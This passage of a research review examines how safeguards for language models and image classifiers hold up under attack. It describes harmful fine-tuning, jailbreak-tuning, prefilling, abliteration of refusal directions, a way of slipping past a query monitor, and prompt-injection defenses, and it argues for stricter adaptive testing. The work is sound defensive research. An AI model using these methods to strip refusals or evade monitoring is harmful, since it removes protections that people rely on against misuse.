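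The score exposes that kind of collapse well but measures resistance poorly. Suppose an undefended model already knows the material, so fine-tuning has no effect on it. If it answers 60% of the hazardous questions and 75% of the general ones correctly throughout, it scores $0.4\times0.75=0.30$, slightly more than the 0.297 of a Llama model protected by circuit breakers. An undefended model can therefore rank high just because it knows little biology. Comparing each defended model with the same model before the defense would avoid this problem, but Dahlgren and Muhamed used Llama 3.1 as the undefended baseline for defenses built on Llama 3.

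### A search over nine attacks

An attacker can vary many settings besides the length of training. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) let the attacker search over settings in *TamperBench*, a benchmark they first released in February 2026 and published at KDD, a data mining conference, that August. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth alters the numbers the model receives as input.

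For each pairing of a model and an attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings. Hossain and colleagues then reported the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that looked dangerous to the judge but would have been much less help to a criminal, because its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

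For every model, at least one attack within that limit raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples whose prompts already contain a jailbreak, produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 when the attack changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. A developer who had tested only ordinary fine-tuning would have missed the strongest attack but still judged the danger fairly well.

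Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had defended and released. They included a model with circuit breakers, a defense designed against jailbreaks rather than fine-tuning. TAR did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, versus about 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A defense called CRL reduced the harm from fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

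Hossain and colleagues also implemented seven defenses and applied each to three models, using the settings in the original papers. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD barely changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacks still succeeded.

An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* named Triplet as a leading defense. The KDD version drops that statement and concludes that current defenses largely fail against a search over attack settings.

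The benchmark's most useful test for judging scope used a weaker attack, with fine-tuning limited to 64 steps and only 2% of the data harmful. Hossain and colleagues ran it because several of the defenses came from papers that assumed milder attackers. They also searched for better settings for the defenses. Against this attack, a tuned version of Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the basic Llama-3-8B model. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness was at least 0.82 whether or not the team had tuned the defense.

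Booster can therefore work well against the attacker its developers considered, at least on some models. A company that sells fine-tuning could limit customers to something like the weaker attack. Someone who downloads the weights faces no such limit, so the milder threat model omitted the most important attacker for open-weight models.

The benchmark is also limited in scope. It tests whether models still refuse harmful requests and leaves out models that never learned the dangerous material, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of its models have eight billion parameters or fewer. In preliminary tests, ordinary harmful fine-tuning worked at least as well on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters as on smaller ones, so size alone is unlikely to protect them.

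### Attacks that need no training

Fine-tuning defenses are based on the assumption that attackers will need to train the model. But the model usually has the harmful knowledge already, and fine-tuning often only removes the refusals that keep the model from using it. If an attacker can remove the refusals more easily another way, they may never attempt the fine-tuning that the defense is meant to stop.

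*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two well-known attacks that involve no gradients or further training: prefilling the start of the model's reply, and abliteration. In abliteration, the attacker finds a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing and edits the weights to remove it. This requires the weights, some sample prompts and enough computing power to run the model.

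Such an attacker is highly plausible. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and they link to lists of models labeled "uncensored" and "abliterated". Someone who wants a model without refusals may only have to download one of these models.

Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM and TAR to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on three sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration.

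| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM's failure makes sense because it is supposed to damage the model when somebody trains it on harmful answers, and abliteration involves no such training. After abliteration, the SEAM model's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

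Prefilling was much weaker on this model, raising SEAM's rate on BeaverTails from 2% to 6% and TAR's from 5% to 9%. Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening phrase for every request, so a more carefully chosen phrase might have worked better.

The rates for abliteration count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it. An attacker would need a way to recognize the successful replies, and most of the 96 attempts would be wasted. But ten versions, chosen in advance using separate requests, achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. Trying ten versions takes very few resources compared with fine-tuning.

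TAR appears to resist abliteration better than SEAM, but the evidence is inconsistent. One table in the paper lists abliteration's success rate against TAR on HarmBench as 33%, while another, which the paper describes as using the same full search, lists it as 77%. On BeaverTails, the rate was 26% in the main results but 83% in a later experiment with a different setup. Abliteration weakens TAR in all of these results, but they vary too much to show how much protection is left.

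Kuo and colleagues also used TAR to preserve refusals, although its developers had reported only weak results for that use. They simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. This version's failure therefore doesn't show that abliteration would restore the biology knowledge the main version suppresses.

The two attacks also differ in whether TAR's stated threat model covered them, though TAR's developers tested neither. Abliteration was covered because it changes the weights, and the threat model gave the attacker unrestricted access to them, although the developers left tampering other than fine-tuning to future work. Prefilling changes no weights and is a kind of jailbreak, and the ICLR version of their paper explicitly excludes jailbreaks. Excluding prefilling is hard to justify for a downloaded model, since anyone who runs it can write the start of a reply.

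Kuo and colleagues presented a shorter account, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, at an ICML 2026 workshop. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another ICML workshop paper from that year, reached a similar conclusion with different models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and SafeLM, which had learned safe behavior during pretraining. Harmful responses rose substantially when the attacks combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling or removed the model's internal representation of refusal. Benchmarks such as JailbreakBench exclude attackers who write the system prompt.

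### Adding abliteration to the training

Kuo and colleagues propose a repair called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. During training, ART abliterates a copy of the model at the layer where this is most effective at eliciting harmful answers. It then changes the original model's weights so that the abliterated copy becomes worse at giving those answers while the original still replies safely. Like the earlier defenses that simulate an attack during training, ART trains against a simulated attack, but it uses abliteration instead of fine-tuning.

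On a Gemma model with one billion parameters, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On the larger Llama model, TAR and ART together lowered the success rate of fine-tuning from 76.6% to 43.0% and that of abliteration from 99% to 67%. ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning. These are real improvements, but abliteration still succeeds often enough that attackers have reason to keep using it.

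ART also extends the same pattern by one attack, since its main results measure protection against prefilling as well as the kind of attack used in its training. An attacker who knows about ART could look for a different way to edit the weights. Kuo and colleagues describe ART as a first step and argue that lasting protection will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

### PATCHER and longer simulated attacks

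A different response is to make the simulated attack stronger. TAR's developers had found that longer simulations gave longer protection, but their method runs a new simulation for every update to the model, so lengthening the simulations soon requires too much computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which uses each simulated attack many times.

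PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps. It records the total change in the weights as an "attack vector" $\delta$. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimize

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta,\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error in predicting safe replies and $\alpha$ is one half. This teaches the model to reply safely both as it is and after the recorded attack has shifted its weights. PATCHER then simulates a new attack on the improved model, and repeats the cycle 15 times. In total, this takes 4,500 steps of simulated attack for 15,000 updates. A new 300-step simulation for every update would take 4.5 million.

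The paper includes a mathematical argument for longer simulations. It considers the error $\sigma$ in the direction of each training update, compared with the ideal direction for resisting an attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. If the simulation lasts $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, and the training steps are small, then

$$\sigma\le\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

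Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ are constants that describe how the two losses change as the weights move. A longer simulation reduces the second term, but the first term grows with the length of the real attack whatever the defender does, and the attacker chooses that length. The result also assumes that the attacker uses the same harmful data and learning rate as the simulation.

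In the main test, the attacker trained a small Qwen model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. The attack changed all the model's weights, which most earlier defenses were not designed for. Afterwards, harmful requests from AdvBench succeeded 18.2% of the time against PATCHER and 56.0% against a model with ordinary safety training. The rates were higher for Booster (57.4%), Vaccine (72.6%) and TAR (91.2%).

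PATCHER therefore gave substantial protection against an attack more than six times as long as its simulations. This is evidence against a strict reading of Zloczower and colleagues' argument, under which protection ends once an attack goes beyond the simulated one. The figures are averages over five random seeds, so they are more reliable than a single run, but the worst of the five would be a better measure of what a determined attacker could achieve.

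The protection was much weaker when the attacker used data from a collection PATCHER wasn't trained on. The 18.2% comes from an attack with examples from BeaverTails, which also supplied PATCHER's training data. With harmful examples from Toxic-DPO instead, attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time against PATCHER and 76.1% against ordinary safety training. Protection also declined as the attacker's dataset grew. PATCHER's developers suggest that training on larger datasets moves the weights in more varied directions, some of which the attack vectors don't cover.

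PATCHER also tests its defense against jailbreak prompts. The GCG jailbreak succeeded 53.5% of the time after ordinary safety training and 15.0% of the time with PATCHER. For PAIR, in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, the rate fell from 95.5% to 53.5%. This is encouraging because few people would expect a defense against changes to the weights to help with prompts. The paper also tests larger models, other proportions of harmful data and several adaptive attacks, so its scope is wider than that of many earlier defenses.

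The main attack still closely resembles the simulation, with the same learning rate and number of examples per step. Changes to the learning rate had exposed weaknesses in TAR. The attack also uses 200 harmful examples, compared with 9,000 in the runs by Zloczower and colleagues. The main experiments don't include abliteration, which Kuo and colleagues had tested against other fine-tuning defenses a month earlier. PATCHER's success against GCG gives some reason to hope that its refusals are harder to remove, but testing this would require abliterating a PATCHER model.

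## How strong an attacker should reviewers demand?

Most of the safeguards described so far failed when somebody attacked them harder than their developers had. A few defenses have provided the protection their developers claimed, largely because the claims were limited. Several researchers also argue that the attackers the field studies are already unrealistic, or so unrestricted that nobody can measure progress against them. Both points are arguments against requiring the strongest imaginable attacker in every paper.

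### Narrow claims that held

Adversarial training has the longest record of these defenses. It trains a classifier on attacked images, choosing the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

This is the worst loss an attacker can cause within the pixel limit, averaged over the training images. The part in brackets is the same bounded attack that researchers use to test classifiers, so the claim is about the same attacker that the classifier is trained against.

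Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Training | No attack | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 42.67% | 2.25% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 81.32% | 51.59% |

Adversarial training gives only partial protection and lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by about ten points, but the protection has lasted. Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramer and colleagues in 2020 found broadly similar accuracy under attack. The training leaves the gradient usable, so attackers can search properly for images that fool the model, and better searches have found relatively few that earlier ones missed.

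Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented at ICML in 2019, comes with a proof. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier gives the winning label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. Then no change to the image smaller than

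$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $R$ is the total (Euclidean) distance between the two images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 84%, then $R$ is about 0.5. The proof relies on the fact that moving a cloud of noise a short distance changes only slightly how much of it falls in any given region. The guarantee therefore covers every attack within the radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet, apart from a small chance of error in estimating $p$.

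Cohen and colleagues guaranteed 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes smaller than 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, a change of 0.5 moves each color value by only about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker who may move every value by eight steps can make a change of about 12 on the same measure. Certification is also slow, since the original experiments classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add that a large gap separates what such proofs guarantee from what known attacks achieve, and that the size of language models makes the gap worse.

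Neither method has solved even the narrow problem. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini showed that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily until about 2020 and then leveled off, despite more than 9,000 papers on the subject. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe robustness to small pixel changes as largely unsolved. The two claims have held because they specify only a modest amount of protection.

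CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, offers a narrow guarantee for AI agents that read untrusted text. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that breaks a security policy, such as sending a private document to a stranger. Text planted in an email can't add a step to the program, however persuasive it is, so the protection doesn't depend on a model recognizing the attack. Agents with this guarantee completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

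Debenedetti and colleagues state that, despite the guarantee, planted text can still make a summary misleading, because a false summary involves no forbidden action, and that a badly written policy may allow something harmful. Nasr and colleagues did not include defenses of this kind in their re-test, so CaMeL's claim is supported by how the system works, not by its having withstood those attacks.

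### Fifteen minutes with common tools

Qi and colleagues compare limited claims like these to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers understand that someone could still open the safe, and they can compare the stated skill, tools and time with the burglars they expect and how soon a guard would arrive.

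The limits on tools and time also don't excuse a weak test, because the tester is an expert who is trying to get in. Qi and colleagues similarly ask developers of safeguards for open-weight models to either test the whole range of changes an attacker could make to the weights, or describe a more limited attacker and test thoroughly against that one.

The comparison works less well for time limits. A safe that holds for 15 minutes is useful because an alarm or a guard may interrupt the burglar. Nobody interrupts a person who is training a downloaded model, so this justification doesn't apply to the limit of 500 training steps in the ICLR version of TAR's claim. Such a limit makes more sense for a model hosted by a company, which can notice repeated attempts and close the account.

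### Why one successful attack is enough

A security claim covers every attacker within its scope. If $A$ is the set of attacks the claim covers and $\tau$ is the highest success rate it allows, the claim is

$$\text{success}(a)\le\tau\quad\text{for every } a\in A$$

One attack above $\tau$ refutes this, however many others fail. An average over attacks, like the one in TAR's preprint, answers a different question.

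Schwinn and colleagues describe the problem in terms of bounds. Let $\delta^*$ be the largest change that any permitted attack could cause in a model's output. Every attack that researchers try gives a lower bound on $\delta^*$, and a proof like the one for randomized smoothing gives an upper bound:

$$\delta_{\text{attack}}\le\delta^*\le\delta_{\text{proof}}$$

Most safeguards for language models have no proof of robustness, so only the lower bound is available. If the attack is weak, that bound can be far below the true value, and reviewers learn very little from a low success rate. White-box attacks usually give the best estimate. They are also consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

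Carlini gives another reason to demand strong attacks, even where nobody expects a malicious user. If someone trying to make a model misbehave can't do it, the model is unlikely to misbehave in that way by chance. Strong attacks therefore also give an estimate of the worst accidents.

A strong attack can take little work. In the same talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defense that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted. The classifier labeled 92% of ordinary images correctly, and the developers' own attack seemed to raise this to 100% on a sample. An attack should never raise accuracy, so he reversed its direction by changing one character, and accuracy fell to 5%. Reviewers can reasonably ask authors for a test like that.

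### Attackers outside the laboratory

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* whether criminals use the attacks that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that resulted from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that attackers have used for decades. Eykholt and colleagues list these as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

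Real attackers also face defenses besides the model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block attacks at scale before the content reaches a deep-learning model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also criticize research that studies models apart from the larger systems they belong to.

Apruzzese and colleagues also found that research papers measure costs poorly. They examined 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defenses from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human work. Attack papers usually counted queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.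 Both teams relied on their own expertise, which query counts leave out.

This evidence justifies asking papers to describe a realistic attacker, but it's a weaker reason to stop testing strong ones. The phishing study covered only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed a gradient attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. A later paper on network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to avoid detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new incident data.

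The argument also doesn't apply to open-weight models. Fine-tuning calculates gradients at every step, and people have fine-tuned thousands of downloadable language models to remove their safeguards. These attackers have a copy of the weights and free software for training them, while someone attacking a hidden spam filter has to guess what it does. Reviewers therefore have good reason to ask for gradient attacks on a safeguard for open-weight models, even if they accept a weaker attacker for a spam filter.

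For chatbots, the objection is that researchers study the wrong strong attacker. The speaker in *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 ICML workshop talk, accepted that attacks based on advanced optimization have their place but argued that they take up a disproportionate share of the literature. Writing a jailbreak by hand is much easier than altering pixels by hand, and many people do it over several messages, which most of this research ignores. The speaker also said that many benchmarks count replies as harmful even when recent industry safety policies would allow them.

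Following this advice would often make tests harder. A reviewer of the circuit breakers paper who asked only for more computing time on GCG would have missed the multi-turn attacks, which require only a chat window. The speaker was more positive about work on AI agents, saying that newer benchmarks set better requirements for the attacker than early work on hijacking did.

### What strict reviewing costs defenders

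Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers treat attacks too leniently and defenses too harshly. They argue that after so many published defenses failed, reviewers began to expect near-perfect defenses and to suspect weak testing even without evidence of it. Authors can rarely run enough new experiments during the short review period to remove that suspicion, so reviewers reject the paper, and researchers lose motivation to improve defenses.

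Eykholt and colleagues' example of leniency is an attack that USENIX Security published in 2023. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to look at a patient's record without triggering the software that detects improper access. The paper assumes that the attacker can inspect the detection model's internals, and also tests an attacker who knows only 30% of a week's access records. In a hospital with about 82,000 accesses a week, 30% is nearly 25,000 records. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working every day would see about 140.

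They also tested a defense that the usual threat model rules out. Many attacks on image classifiers send a series of nearly identical images, so a monitor can store the last 50 queries and flag any new one that closely resembles an earlier one. On an adversarially trained classifier, one such monitor caught 93 of 100 white-box attacks and 87 of 100 black-box attacks before they succeeded. When the attacker sent 35 rounds of harmless images between attack rounds, the monitor still caught 75 of the white-box attacks, but longer gaps let almost all attacks succeed.

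This shows that a defense can be useful without being unbreakable, because longer gaps slow the attacker down and perhaps cost them money. But the white-box figure is less meaningful than the black-box one, because someone with a copy of the weights can prepare the image privately and send only the finished version, leaving the monitor nothing to compare it with. The defense is reasonable for a service that keeps its model private, and a reviewer who rejected it for failing against someone with the weights would be applying the wrong threat model.

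Eykholt and colleagues describe reviewers as severe but offer little data on how reviewers behave. The published reviews of the two image defenses from NeurIPS 2019 don't show that severity, since both papers were accepted even though requests for stronger attacks went unmet. But reviews of accepted papers can't show how many useful defenses reviewers rejected.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, looked for the effect in the literature instead, classifying 1,162 papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security. Of these, 644 were attack papers and 518 were defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on which overviews the sample includes. An overview of black-box attacks cited 172 attack and 5 defense papers, while one of defenses with proofs cited 19 attack and 162 defense papers.

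Differences between conferences are more informative. Among the cited papers, security venues published 2.1 attack papers for every defense paper, and USENIX Security published 3.5. At NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, defense papers were slightly more common than attack papers. These three conferences published most of the defenses that failed in the earlier re-tests, so a general lack of reward for defense work is unlikely to explain those failures. Zhang counted only published, cited papers, so these ratios can't show whether reviewers rejected defenses unfairly.

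Zhang's explanation of why defense papers are harder to write is more convincing than the count. An attack paper has to show that one attack works on one system. A defense paper implicitly claims that no attack within its scope works, and it must also keep the model useful. Reviewers can't remove this difference, but they can make it more manageable by accepting a narrow scope when authors state it clearly and test the defense well within it. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly see value in defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

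### Attackers without limits

Rando and colleagues argue instead that research on language models has become too open-ended for researchers to measure progress. Image researchers at least shared the pixel limit. Language-model attackers may usually send any text, and in work on fine-tuning and unlearning they may also change the model. They don't have to keep the model generally useful, as long as it gives them the information they want.

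Success is also harder to define. A misclassified cat is an obvious error, but people disagree about which replies are harmful, and automated judges make mistakes. A defense can score well by using a filter that resembles the judge, because it blocks the replies that the judge would have marked as harmful.

Searching for attacks has also become less reliable. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defense for images works, but he doesn't think anyone can do this for a language model. A failed automated attack may only mean that the algorithm wasn't good enough.

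Rando and colleagues recommend that authors say whether a paper is meant to address real-world security or advance scientific understanding. A security paper can study a vaguely defined problem if the possible harm is clear. A paper meant to advance understanding should choose a formal problem that others can measure, even if it's artificial. Reviewers would then judge each paper by its purpose, which would also answer the objection that Gilmer and colleagues raised in 2018 to papers on image defenses.

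Their title goes too far, though. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood far more fine-tuning than earlier safeguards, which is measurable progress under a very permissive threat model. CaMeL shows that a defense for language models can have a principled basis if it protects the system around the model. Carlini and Tramer, who called for well-defined problems in the paper with Rando and colleagues, helped to solve one in CaMeL.

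Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler problems that researchers could study separately. One is to test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect more reliably than it can judge general harmfulness. Another is to train a model to withhold a secret unless the user enters a particular hidden input. Researchers would know that a successful input exists, so they could attribute any failure to find one to the attack.

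A hidden input would let researchers measure an attack's strength before using it to judge a defense. It would replace a check that image researchers have long relied on, that an attack with no limit on how much it changes the pixels should always succeed. That check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often fail even when they can use any text.

Simple problems can also mislead. An algorithm that finds hidden inputs well might be poor at persuading a model to ignore its safety training. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that putting harmful requests in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. People discovered that weakness, which the automated attacks of the time had not revealed.

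### Narrow scope and adaptive attacks

These proposals are mostly compatible with the demand for adaptive attacks. Rando and colleagues want to limit what the attacker may do, while the demand for adaptive attacks concerns how hard the tester tries within those limits. Image researchers did both when they fixed the pixel limit and then designed attacks for each defense. Schwinn and colleagues still call adaptive attacks crucial for reliable tests.

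Reviewers can therefore judge a paper's scope separately from the strength of its attacks. The scope should depend on who could plausibly attack the system in use. A safeguard for downloadable models needs to cover attackers who change the weights, but a filter on a private service doesn't. If the scope is reasonable and clearly stated, tests against attackers outside it belong in a different paper. Whatever the scope, the test should use the strongest attack the authors can find within it.

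Schwinn and colleagues say reviewers should actively discourage attacks that have no open-source code or don't belong to an established benchmark. But an adaptive attack is usually new and made for one defense, so a reviewer who strictly applied the benchmark requirement would discourage the most informative test. It is sensible to ask for both standard attacks, for comparison, and an attack designed for the defense, whose code the authors release.

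Schwinn and colleagues wanted standard tests partly because they expected few outsiders to re-test language-model defenses, given the resources required. But within about 18 months, separate teams had re-tested prompt-injection filters, jailbreak defenses and safeguards against fine-tuning. Language models now write many of the attacks, and the search that Nasr and colleagues used often needed only a few dozen queries. Reviewers can therefore more reasonably ask authors for adaptive tests than they could in early 2025.

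### What reviewers can require

The least demanding requirement is an explicit statement of scope, which makes a paper's claims possible to refute. In 2020, Carlini criticized InstaHide, a method for protecting private training data, because its paper called the method private without defining what that meant. Nobody could refute the claim, because an attack needs a specific claim to break. USENIX will require a threat model in machine learning papers for its 2027 symposium, so it's too early to know whether the requirement improves the papers.

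The NeurIPS checklist didn't lead the circuit breakers team to mention the single-message limit in their abstract, so a form alone probably won't be enough. A stricter rule could require abstracts to state important exclusions, as the *Deep Ignorance* abstract does.

Adaptive attacks have a longer record, but including such a test isn't enough, since Tramer and colleagues broke 13 image defenses that had already been tested this way. Reviewers also need a way to judge the test's quality. They can ask for the worst result of several runs, check that stronger attackers do at least as well as weaker ones, and insist on working code. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only half of the papers they examined had released their code. If conferences listed these requirements in the call for papers, authors could plan the experiments in advance instead of attempting them in a few weeks of review.

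The evidence is strongest for shared benchmarks, though only for measurement. Public leaderboards for image classifiers used fixed attack settings and excluded defenses that were hard to test, such as those that relied on randomness. This made results comparable and let Carlini show that progress had stalled. But a leaderboard can't replace an attack designed for a specific defense, because many defenses don't fit a standard package like AutoAttack. For fine-tuning, *TamperBench* comes closer to an adaptive test because it searches for the most damaging settings for each model.

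### A track for refutations

Some errors will get past any set of requirements. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences have no good way to correct them. The largest machine learning conferences generally can't force authors to withdraw a flawed paper or attach a correction to it. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them, and independent experts don't check them.

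Schaeffer and colleagues propose a separate track at conferences such as NeurIPS for papers that challenge earlier work. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant, and would not mark it down for lacking a new method. The original paper's authors could respond during review. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it concerns, so that readers of one would find the other.

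Past re-tests of safeguards support part of this case. Conferences have accepted broad re-tests, including the study of TAR and RepNoise at ICLR 2025 and the 2020 study of 13 image defenses, which was accepted despite reviewers' doubts about its novelty. Refutations of a single paper have often appeared outside conferences. Carlini described the broken defense from the 2024 IEEE symposium in his own article, and Confirm Labs published its early attacks on circuit breakers in a blog post. A researcher who finds one serious error may have to find several more before a conference will publish the work.

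Some venues already accept critical work. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites studies that try to reproduce earlier results and gives them a special certification, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR 2018, now holds its own conference. Schaeffer and colleagues consider these venues useful but less visible, and too focused on whether an experiment gives the same result twice. Many of the broken defenses would pass that check. For example, RepNoise's published result was fully reproducible.

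A refutation can also be wrong. One team reported that an image defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found mistakes in its own experiments and revised its claims. This is a good reason to have experts review critiques and let the original authors reply, neither of which a blog post guarantees.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that little peer-reviewed evidence exists on critiques published after a paper's acceptance, and they rely partly on anecdotes. They cite as a precedent the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which the conference created because its usual standards discouraged that work. The track shows that a conference can change what it rewards, but not that refutations would improve later defenses. They suggest starting with a pilot. It could test for that improvement by tracking whether later papers stop relying on refuted defenses and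 whether new defenses hold up better when outsiders attack them.
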